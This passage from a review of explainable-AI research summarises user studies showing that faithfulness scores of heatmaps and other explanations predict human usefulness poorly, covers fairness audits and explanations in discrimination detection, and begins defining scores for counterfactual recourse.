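After screening, Colin and colleagues analysed 242 people on the husky task, 240 on the leaves and 241 on the foxes. These were the Utility scores:

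| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than no explanation on the husky task. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on the leaf task, and no method did on the fox task.

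The placebo results rule out one explanation for the gains, that people pay more attention when there is a heatmap to look at. Colin and colleagues also suggested that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for that is weak, since the placebo group did slightly better on the leaves than the group without heatmaps.

The benefits may also be smaller for ordinary users, because Colin and colleagues tested only people who had already shown that they could use a heatmap. Before the experiment, participants practised using heatmaps to predict a network's output for five pictures of cats, and the researchers excluded anyone who got one wrong.

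### Deletion scores did not predict Utility

Colin and colleagues then calculated a deletion score for every method on every task and plotted it against Utility. They found at best a weak relation, and possibly a negative one. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a version of faithfulness correlation predicted Utility no better.

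In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, also from 2021, Biessmann and Refiano measured how quickly and accurately people labelled images with the help of different explanations. They too found that scores calculated without people did not indicate which explanations were useful.

The heatmaps failed to help people on the fox task, even though their deletion scores were no worse than on the other two tasks. So a good score is not enough to make an explanation useful, and a lack of faithfulness, at least as deletion measures it, doesn't explain the failure. But none of the six methods differed reliably from having no explanation, so their order on this task may be mostly chance and can't show which score ranks them best.

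That leaves six methods on each of two tasks. The experiment didn't test whether making a method more faithful makes it less useful, although Colin and colleagues wrote that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seemed to reduce usefulness. The methods also differ in many ways other than faithfulness. For example, Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs and gradient saliency produces scattered specks, and people may find blobs easier to read however faithful they are.

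Combining the tasks in one plot is also a problem because the highest possible Utility differed between them. People who studied the leaves without heatmaps already predicted the network correctly about 75% of the time, compared with about 62% on the husky task. Even perfect predictions would therefore have given a Utility of only about 1.33 on the leaves, but 1.63 on the husky task. The lower scores on the leaves partly reflect how much people had learned without heatmaps.

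The experiment is good evidence against using deletion scores to choose among these six methods, but much weaker evidence that faithfulness itself doesn't matter. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, so a different replacement value might have changed the result.

### No single ranking fits both tasks

The Utility table also shows why a general ranking of explanation methods can't work. Here are the ranks on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, with tied methods sharing a rank:

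| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4.5 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3 |
| Gradient saliency | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 5.5 | 6 |

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For these two rankings, it is about −0.13.

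If a fixed ranking of the six methods by faithfulness matched the husky results perfectly, its correlation with the leaf results would be −0.13. A fixed ranking that predicted both sets of results equally well could have a correlation of at most √((1 − 0.13)/2) = 0.66 with each. Measuring faithfulness more accurately would not raise this limit, because it comes from the difference between the two tasks' results.

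The figure of −0.13 is uncertain because it is based on six methods, and five of them had Utility scores between 1.10 and 1.13 on the leaves. Repeating the experiment could easily change their order. The two tasks also used different networks, so the change in ranking may be due to the network as well as the task.

Researchers calculate a deletion score separately for each network and set of images, so its ranking of explanation methods can differ between them. In principle it could favour Grad-CAM for the husky network and gradient saliency for the leaf network, but its ranking did not shift in this way in Colin and colleagues' results.

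They suggest that the size of the relevant features explains the reversal. The husky network relies on the background, which fills a large part of the picture. Gradient saliency breaks the background up into specks, which people may not recognise as one area, while Grad-CAM and occlusion highlight it as a single region. The leaf network seems to rely on veins and edges. Gradient saliency can pick these out, but Grad-CAM's heatmap is too coarse, and each occlusion patch is a tenth as wide as the image. If this is right, a developer would need to know roughly what kind of feature a network uses before choosing a method to identify it. SmoothGrad would be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know, since it was the only method that helped significantly on both tasks.

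### Heatmaps show where, not what

Colin and colleagues also tried to explain why heatmaps failed on the foxes. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If it highlights a fox's ears, the network may be responding to their length, shape or colour. Kit foxes and red foxes both have ears, so knowing that the ears matter doesn't tell a person which fox the network will choose. Location is enough when the background indicates the answer, because anyone can see whether the background is snow or grass.

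They tested this idea by cutting out the patches that each method ranked highest and using a program to estimate how similar the patches from the two classes would look to a person. The more alike the patches look, the less a heatmap should help. Similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for the husky task and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the fox task. Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and Utility, a much clearer relation than any faithfulness score had with Utility.

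The leaf results fit this idea less well. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method had on the foxes, yet its heatmaps helped people significantly. So there can't be a fixed level of similarity above which heatmaps stop working, as Colin and colleagues thought there might be. They also proposed the idea after seeing heatmaps fail on the foxes, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

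Other experiments also suggest that people learn something from heatmaps but often can't apply it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that heatmaps helped people identify some of the image features that a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting the network's output for new images.

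Supplying the missing "what" information may be necessary on tasks like the foxes, but it is not sufficient. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment by Sixt and colleagues in which people tried to identify the features that biased a network's predictions. The experiment tested counterfactual images, which show what would have to look different for the network to change its answer, and explanations based on named concepts. Neither improved on having no explanation.

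### Deciding whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to accept or reject a network's label for a photograph, a task closer to most practical uses than predicting the network's output. One group of 161 people judged labels for ImageNet photographs of everyday objects and animals, and another group of 159 judged labels for dog breeds. Each person made 30 decisions that counted.

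Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence in it. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw one of these:

- Grad-CAM: a heatmap of the regions that contributed to the label.
- Extremal Perturbation: a heatmap of the small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in the label as high as possible.
- Object detector: a heatmap of the main object in the picture, from a program that doesn't use the network being explained. It serves as a placebo.
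- Nearest neighbours: three training images with the same label that are most similar to the photograph, according to the network's own internal representation.

A third of the photographs had the right label, a third had a wrong one, and a third had a wrong one because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool the network. These were the average accuracies:

| What people saw | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
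|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the placebo. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone. Someone who doesn't know dogs may accept a wrong label because the neighbours look just like the dog in the photograph, even though they are a different breed.

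Heatmaps look better if we count only unaltered photographs and weight them by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday images, the network's confidence would then be enough to judge 80.8% of labels correctly. People who saw the confidence score got 84.8% right, and with heatmaps accuracy rose to as much as 88.8%. But the object detector's heatmaps also raised accuracy well above the network's alone, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from drawing attention to the main object, which requires no information about the network.

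Nguyen and colleagues repeated the task with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw nearest neighbours judged 76.7% of labels correctly, and the five who saw Grad-CAM judged 68.0% correctly. The groups are tiny, but nearest neighbours also did better than Grad-CAM among the other participants. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of behavioural experiments, found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps. That is a problem for faithfulness scores too, because a deletion score is calculated from a ranking of pixels and so can't compare a heatmap with three photographs.

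### Localisation scores and correct labels

Nguyen and colleagues also correlated people's accuracy on each image with three localisation scores for its heatmap. Two were the pointing game and intersection over union (IoU). The third counts a heatmap as correct if a box around its bright part has an IoU of more than 0.5 with the box people drew around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday images, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images.

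Nguyen and colleagues did not compare people's accuracy with any faithfulness score, and localisation scores measure agreement with people rather than faithfulness. Their result still often appears in discussions of faithfulness. For example, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a survey of research on whether more correct explanations improve people's understanding.

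The comparison is also limited to photographs that the network labelled correctly, 150 from each set, so the right decision was always to accept the label. A heatmap that highlights a dog may well encourage people to accept the label "dog", but the correlations can't show whether it would help them reject a wrong label, which is harder and more valuable.

Noise in the accuracy figures will also have weakened the correlations. On average, only about two people judged each photograph with each explanation, so the accuracy for a photograph was often 0%, 50% or 100%. Before the main study, Nguyen and colleagues had dropped gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their heatmaps looked too noisy to be useful. This left two methods that already did well on localisation scores. The study shows that localisation scores are a poor guide to which heatmaps help people recognise a correct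 label, but it doesn't settle whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness.

### Deletion and insertion pointed in different directions

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used faithfulness scores in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology and analysed the results of 166 of them. Each participant worked with heatmaps from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME).

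There were 12 rounds, each about one class of ImageNet photographs. Participants studied three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class the network gets right. They then looked at six more photographs and said which ones the network would classify correctly. Here are the results, with three faithfulness scores and one localisation score for the same heatmaps:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
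|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about the six photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

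Monotonicity here is the correlation between the heatmap's values and the network's output as pixels are added back. People who saw Grad-CAM were significantly better at estimating accuracy than the LIME and Guided Backprop groups. They were also significantly better than the LIME group at predicting which photographs the network would get right, but not significantly better than the Guided Backprop group. The differences were small, and because every group saw heatmaps, we can't tell whether any of the methods was better than no heatmap.

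Guided Backprop had by far the best deletion score, but there was already reason to doubt that its heatmaps reflect what a network has learned, because they had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues overwrote a network's weights. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, and people also performed best with it. This is weak evidence for insertion, since a score that ranked the three methods at random would have a one in three chance of putting the best one first. But the conclusion that the most faithful method was not the most useful depends on preferring deletion or monotonicity to insertion.

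Kares and colleagues also tested whether, among heatmaps from the same method, people did better on the classes where the heatmaps had better scores. For deletion, they did in two of the three groups. A deletion score that was worse by 0.1 was associated with an error about 2.4 percentage points larger in the LIME group and about 4.3 points larger in the Guided Backprop group. There was no significant relation in the Grad-CAM group.

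This is a rare case in which a standard faithfulness score relates to people's performance in the expected direction. It is compatible with deletion's failure to pick the best method. A score could help a developer decide which of LIME's heatmaps to rely on and still be useless for choosing between LIME and Grad-CAM, because only heatmaps from the same method look broadly alike.

The other two faithfulness scores did worse. People made larger errors on classes with better insertion scores in the LIME group, and on classes with better monotonicity scores in the Guided Backprop group. Kares and colleagues concluded that such scores can complement experiments with people but not replace them.

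Neither the encouraging nor the discouraging results are very secure. All the participants judged the same 12 classes, so anything that made a class easy to judge could produce a relation with the scores. For instance, people who assume that a network is right about 80% of the time will make small errors on every class where it is. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, which makes the results look more certain than 12 classes can justify.

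### Changing only the correctness of an explanation

In all these comparisons, the heatmaps differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. Baer and colleagues avoided this by making their own explanations, which looked alike but were correct to different degrees. They told 200 people that an AI sorted curves into class A or class B, but there was no actual model. The researchers had hidden a peak in every class A curve and a valley in every class B curve, and that feature alone determined the supposed AI's answer.

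The peak or valley that determined the class took up 15% of the curve. The rest rose and fell at random, with other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to know which one to look at. The heatmap's location did not reveal the class, since a peak or a valley could appear anywhere on the curve.

To make an explanation less correct, Baer and colleagues moved the highlighted region sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive feature. Each participant saw heatmaps of one kind. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one. They then did another 20 without feedback but with the heatmaps still on the screen. These were the results:

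| How much of the feature the heatmap covered | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. More correct explanations helped people predict the AI. People were significantly less accurate when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, and the drop in accuracy from 85% to 70% correctness was also significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 15-point drop to a very slight improvement.

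People did no worse at 55% than at 70%, so Baer and colleagues suggest that explanations stop being useful below a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. A simpler possibility is that people were already close to guessing at 70% and had almost no room to get worse. The estimated drop in people's accuracy was similar from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%, as we would expect if accuracy declined steadily until it reached the level of guessing.

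On either reading, a developer who chooses a moderately more correct method may gain nothing if all the available explanations are poor, but a lot if they are good. A score could therefore predict usefulness over only part of its range. Nobody knows where existing methods would fall on this scale, because Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a feature they had planted, and a deletion score of 0.1 can't be converted into a percentage overlap.

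Even when the explanations were 100% correct, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and many of the others did little better than guessing. When asked about the rule, some people described only the highlighted areas, so they may not have realised they were supposed to look at the curve underneath.

Even among the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two said they had found no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. But a developer who wants to repair a fault, or an auditor who has to report a bias, must be able to say what it is. That people can predict a model is therefore weaker evidence that an explanation would help a developer or auditor than it might seem.

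Baer and colleagues cite three earlier experiments that also changed explanations on purpose. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI's help, and gave some of them explanations that contradicted the picture. Those explanations made people less accurate, especially those who were not bird experts. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm with architectural styles, and Cabitza and colleagues with logic puzzles. These explanations were wrong about the bird, building or puzzle, but not necessarily about the model. If the model had relied on a mistaken reason, a faithful explanation would have repeated the mistake.

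Baer and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence that faithfulness can make a difference to people, while Colin and colleagues' result is evidence that deletion scores don't identify the most useful method. The two results are compatible, because a large change in correctness has a visible effect when nothing else changes. When methods also differ in coarseness, noise and format, those differences may matter more than any difference in faithfulness, and deletion scores may not measure faithfulness very well.

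### Ratings are not performance

Asking people what they think of an explanation costs less than measuring what they can do with it. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings of this kind for the PASTA benchmark. They trained 24 people to rate explanations from 20 methods on a five-point scale. Raters judged, for example, whether an explanation matched the one they would have given, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand.

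Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the ratings with faithfulness scores for the heatmaps. They calculated the scores using four ways of replacing pixels, including ROAD, which fills in missing pixels from their neighbours. With ROAD, the correlations for those three questions were all about 0.03. The highest correlations, between 0.08 and 0.11, came from covering the pixels with black patches. Even these were statistically significant only because the sample was so large, and they are too small to be useful in practice.

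Ratings were more clearly linked to stability. The more a heatmap changed when the researchers added a little noise to the image, the less it resembled the explanation raters would have given, with a correlation of −0.26. People can see whether a heatmap looks sensible, but not whether it reflects what the network relies on, and a stable method may produce sensible-looking heatmaps more often.

Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that people's ratings and faithfulness scores measure complementary things, which seems right. They also write that people are good at assessing how useful an explanation is, but their data don't show this, because nobody in the study used an explanation for a task. The ratings measure plausibility, so their near-zero correlation with faithfulness scores supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that plausibility and faithfulness are different. It doesn't show whether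 faithful explanations improve people's performance.

The studies that collected both ratings and performance suggest that people's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, people were equally satisfied with all three kinds of heatmap and trusted them equally, although Grad-CAM led to better estimates of the network's accuracy. Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped.

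Baer and colleagues also found that users who had been misled by an explanation could not be relied on to report it. Among people whose heatmaps covered only 55% of the decisive feature, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. People's ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly close to zero when the explanations were less correct.

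## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice discrimination

A lender may be breaking the law if its model marks people down for their ethnicity. Ethnicity and sex are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law restricts discrimination. Discrimination is harder to notice than a mistake such as recognising huskies by the snow behind them. People disagree about what is unfair, and a model that never receives a protected attribute can still rely on a proxy, a feature such as a postcode that correlates with it.

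### Ratings of fairness depended on people's prior views

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American crowd workers to judge software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained two simple models on records from Broward County, Florida. One used the original data and gave race a weight of 0.177. For the other they first processed the data to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight to −0.036. Each participant saw predictions from one model with one of four styles of explanation:

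- Influence: plus and minus signs that show how strongly each feature counts in the model.
- Demographic: the percentage of past defendants in each category, such as each age group, who had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity: the changes that would reverse the prediction, such as a different race. This is a counterfactual explanation.
- Case-based: the percentage of past defendants with identical features who had the predicted outcome.

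Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. In two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants gave lower ratings to those two, and to the model trained on the original data.

Participants distinguished race-dependent predictions from the others significantly better with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations. The influence explanations were faithful, since their signs came from the model's weights. But the signs were the same for every defendant, so participants had to work out for themselves whether race had changed the prediction in a particular case.

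Case-based explanations do not show how the model weighs race, but they seemed to help participants distinguish the two kinds of prediction better than influence explanations did, although that difference may be chance. This is probably because race reversed only the most uncertain predictions, and participants could recognise the uncertainty when barely half of the identical defendants had reoffended. They may have been objecting to that uncertainty without noticing anything about race.

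About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and these participants did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. Sensitivity explanations that mentioned race lowered fairness ratings only among people who already objected to its use. Dodge and colleagues measured opinions and did not ask anyone to identify the biased model. Every participant saw an explanation, so we can't tell how people would have rated the predictions without one.

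### Two faithful explanations of the same recommendations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and paid a bonus for every correct answer. A model recommended an answer for each biography. It misclassified three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

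The researchers trained two models. One used words relevant to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". They chose biographies on which both models gave the same recommendation. Some participants saw the job-related words highlighted, some saw the gendered words highlighted, and the rest saw only the recommendations. The researchers used simple models so that the highlights would be faithful.

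| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words overrode the model more often than those who saw job-related words, by 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at telling which recommendations were wrong, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. Participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest, and the extra overrides included both right and wrong recommendations.

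The explanations did change who was misclassified. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men professors. Explanations that showed gendered words reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while those that showed job-related words widened it. The gap narrowed because participants labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not this was correct.

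Every group saw the same recommendations with the same errors, so a faithfulness score could not have predicted these differences. People reacted to whether the highlighted words looked sexist. If none of the words look sexist, people may trust a model whose errors still follow gender stereotypes.

### A faithful explanation that names only the proxy

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of income, takes away 20 if they live in the north of town, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant from the north who earns £35,000 gets 70 − 20 = 50 points, so the lender rejects them. An explanation of this decision lists +70 for income and −20 for living in the north. Removing either feature changes the total by exactly the stated amount, so the explanation has an infidelity of 0, the best possible score.

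The model doesn't use ethnicity, so the explanation doesn't include it. A sensitivity explanation wouldn't include it either, since changing only the applicant's ethnicity would leave the total at 50.

Now suppose that 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 1,000 to the majority. In both groups and both parts of town, half earn £35,000 and half earn £45,000. The lender therefore approves everyone in the south, but only the better-paid half in the north. The approval rates depend on who lives where:

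| | Minority applicants living in the north | Majority applicants living in the north | Minority applicants approved | Majority applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated town | 80% | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Mixed town | 45% | 45% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The rejected applicant would get the same explanation, with the same perfect faithfulness score, in either town. The score measures how closely an explanation matches the model, and the towns differ only in their populations, so a reader couldn't tell from even a flawless explanation which town they are in.

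The missing fact is the correlation between living in the north and belonging to the minority, which is 0.70 in the segregated town and 0 in the mixed one. Anyone who learns that 800 of the 900 northern applicants in the segregated town belong to the minority can see who the penalty affects.

Some institutions already check for such correlations. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes reviewers who keep green, yellow and red lists of features, but notes that it is unclear where to set thresholds that work for different groups. If a minority made up 1% of applicants and all of them lived in the north, where 45% of all applicants lived, the correlation between belonging to the minority and living in the north would be only 0.11. A reviewer might put the feature on the green list even though the penalty applied to every member of the minority.

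### Telling people about the correlation

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether this kind of information helps. They analysed the decisions of 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from an American lending website, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender and made the men more likely to have repaid. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used an invented university, which could be a women's college.

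Participants first judged ten applications. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much certain features had contributed. The bars came directly from the model's weights but covered only six of its 15 features.

Explanations lowered people's ratings of the model's fairness by 0.89 on a five-point scale when it used gender, but made no significant difference to the ratings when it used university. In both cases, explanations made people's decisions less fair. They lowered the acceptance rate for women by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 when it used university, but did not significantly change the rate for men. Some people who saw a negative bar for a women's college concluded that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

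The researchers then told everyone that the model had accepted women at only about two thirds of the rate for men. American guidelines treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of discrimination. In the university version, some participants also saw how strongly each university was associated with gender. The others received only a general warning that models can use proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applications. These were the effects when the model used university:

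| Information added | Change in fairness rating | Change in the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Acceptance figures, without explanations | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Acceptance figures and correlations, without explanations | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Acceptance figures, with explanations | −0.43 | +0.10 |
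| Acceptance figures and correlations, with explanations | −0.66 | +0.16 |

The first row compares people with and without explanations. The other rows compare the same people before and after they received the extra information, so some of the change may have come from practice.

The correlations made people more aware of the bias whether or not they had explanations, but only people with explanations made significantly fairer decisions. They could see both that a college was a women's college and that it had counted against this applicant. Their acceptance ratio was still only 0.03 higher than that of people who had received neither explanations nor extra information, and the difference was not significant, so the extra information mostly just undid the harm the explanations had done.

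### Explanations of hate-speech classifiers

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, checked by computer whether explanations contain evidence of bias, and compared the results with faithfulness scores. They studied models that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. To measure the bias in a prediction, they replaced words for one group, such as "black", with words for another and recorded how much the model's output changed. They then tested whether explanations gave the group words more importance when the prediction was more biased.

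The best explanation methods identified biased predictions reasonably well. For racial bias, the highest correlation between bias and the importance a method gave to words for groups was 0.66 with BERT and 0.32 with Qwen3-4B, a more recent language model. Even the weaker correlation could help an auditor narrow the search. The researchers used one gradient method to split Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by the importance it gave those words. Swapping the words changed the output by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-importance half and 0.09 in the other.

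Faithfulness scores were a poor guide to which methods would find bias. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Correlation with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Attention, which uses the network's own weighting of words | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |
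| Occlusion, ignoring plus and minus signs | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Ignoring the signs lets a word rank highly even if it pushed the model away from its prediction. Removing such a word makes the model more confident, which lowers the comprehensiveness score. But an auditor wants to know whether a word for an ethnic group had a strong effect in either direction. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage here because it removes the word, which is similar to swapping it.

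Wang and colleagues found no clear link between an explanation method's faithfulness and its ability to find bias, and they advise against choosing methods for fairness work by faithfulness alone. For the 15 methods they tested on BERT, the rank correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.04 for comprehensiveness and 0.21 for sufficiency, counting lower sufficiency as better. For Qwen3-4B, they are 0.56 and 0.20. Comprehensiveness may therefore have helped predict which methods find bias in one of the two models. But several methods are variants of one another, and the highest of four correlations tends to overstate the link.

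In a small follow-up, six people looked at highlighted words in 48 comments and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the measured bias when the highlights came from occlusion without signs. The correlation was only 0.12 for the method they found easiest to interpret, a version of gradient times input. Nobody rated the predictions without seeing highlights, so we don't know whether the highlights helped.

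These tests resemble the version of Goyal and colleagues' experiment in which the model used gender directly, because the comments name the group. A classifier that penalised a dialect would be harder to catch, since an auditor who checks only the words that name groups would not check words typical of the dialect.

### Explanations compared with a statistical audit

An auditor can also ignore explanations and compare outcomes by group. Wachter and colleagues expected this to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. In the segregated town, the lender approves 600 of the 1,000 minority applicants and 950 of the 1,000 majority applicants. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.63, well below four fifths, and the auditor can calculate it without knowing that the model uses location.

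Participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment had too few cases to do this. The difference between three out of five men and two out of five women is one person. If the same rates held for 100 men and 100 women, the gap would be almost three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

Wang and colleagues compared explanations with direct measurement as ways to pick the fairest of several classifiers. For the direct measurement, they swapped the words that name groups in 200 to 500 comments and ranked the classifiers by how much their outputs changed. No explanation method consistently matched this ranking, and explanations often took more computation. But when the aim was to predict gaps in error rates between groups, neither explanations nor the gaps measured on those few hundred comments did better than chance, so an audit of group outcomes may need far more data.

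It also requires information on who belongs to which group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) offers a tool for cases where it is missing. The tool searches the data for signs of bias without using demographic groups, and human experts then assess whether what it finds is discrimination.

Developers can manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, which makes explanations less reliable as evidence of whether a model discriminates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations made discriminatory models look fair.

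A faithful explanation can help an auditor find the cause of a gap in approval rates, which the rates alone don't show. Once the auditor in the segregated town has found the gap, the explanation identifies the 20-point penalty, and the correlation shows why it falls mainly on the minority. Without the approval rates, the auditor might have had no reason to question the penalty.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method flags individual hiring decisions that protected attributes changed and explains why, so reviewers have fewer decisions to check. Correcting the scores narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because candidates' qualifications also acted partly as proxies for protected attributes. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations change reviewers' decisions.

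## Recourse studies: do distance and cost scores predict what people accept and do?

Counterfactual explanations can tell a rejected loan applicant what to change to get the loan. Every counterfactual that actually reverses the model's decision is faithful, so researchers compare counterfactuals by how many changes they require and how large, realistic and difficult those changes are.

By 2025 researchers had proposed over 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, 2025), but few had been tested with users. A 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues found that only 21% of studies tested a specific counterfactual method on people and only 7% compared methods that way (cited in Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*,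 2025).

### Scoring two ways to get the loan

The rejected applicant from the points-based loan example earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has three years of credit history. They have 42 points and need 72. They could reach exactly 72 either by clearing the whole debt or by earning £7,500 more and paying off £5,000 of the debt.

Recourse studies commonly use five scores. In the formulas, x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model and y* is the decision the person wants. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

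- Validity = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y*]. This is the share of N counterfactuals that produce the decision the person wants.
- Proximity = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / Mⱼ. This adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each one by a measure Mⱼ of how much feature j varies. Lower is better.
- Sparsity = Σ 1[xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ]. This is the number of features that change. Lower is better.
- Closeness to the data = (1/k) × Σ d(x′, zᵢ). This is the average distance between the altered application and the k real applications most like it. A low value suggests that people like this exist.
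- Cost = Σ wⱼ × |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / Mⱼ. This is proximity with a weight wⱼ for how hard feature j is to change. Lower is better.

As before, M is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. Suppose the real applicant most like the debt-free version earned £32,000 and owed £2,000, and the one most like the other version earned £40,000 and owed £5,000, both with three years of credit history. A change in income might be four times as hard as a change in debt for someone with savings, while a change in debt might be four times as hard for someone who has no savings but can work extra shifts.

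| Score | Clear the £10,000 debt | Earn £7,500 more and pay off £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 | 1 |
| Proximity | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 7.5 ÷ 10 + 5 ÷ 4 = 2.0 |
| Sparsity | 1 | 2 |
| Closeness to the data (k = 1) | 2 ÷ 10 + 2 ÷ 4 = 0.7 | 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.25 |
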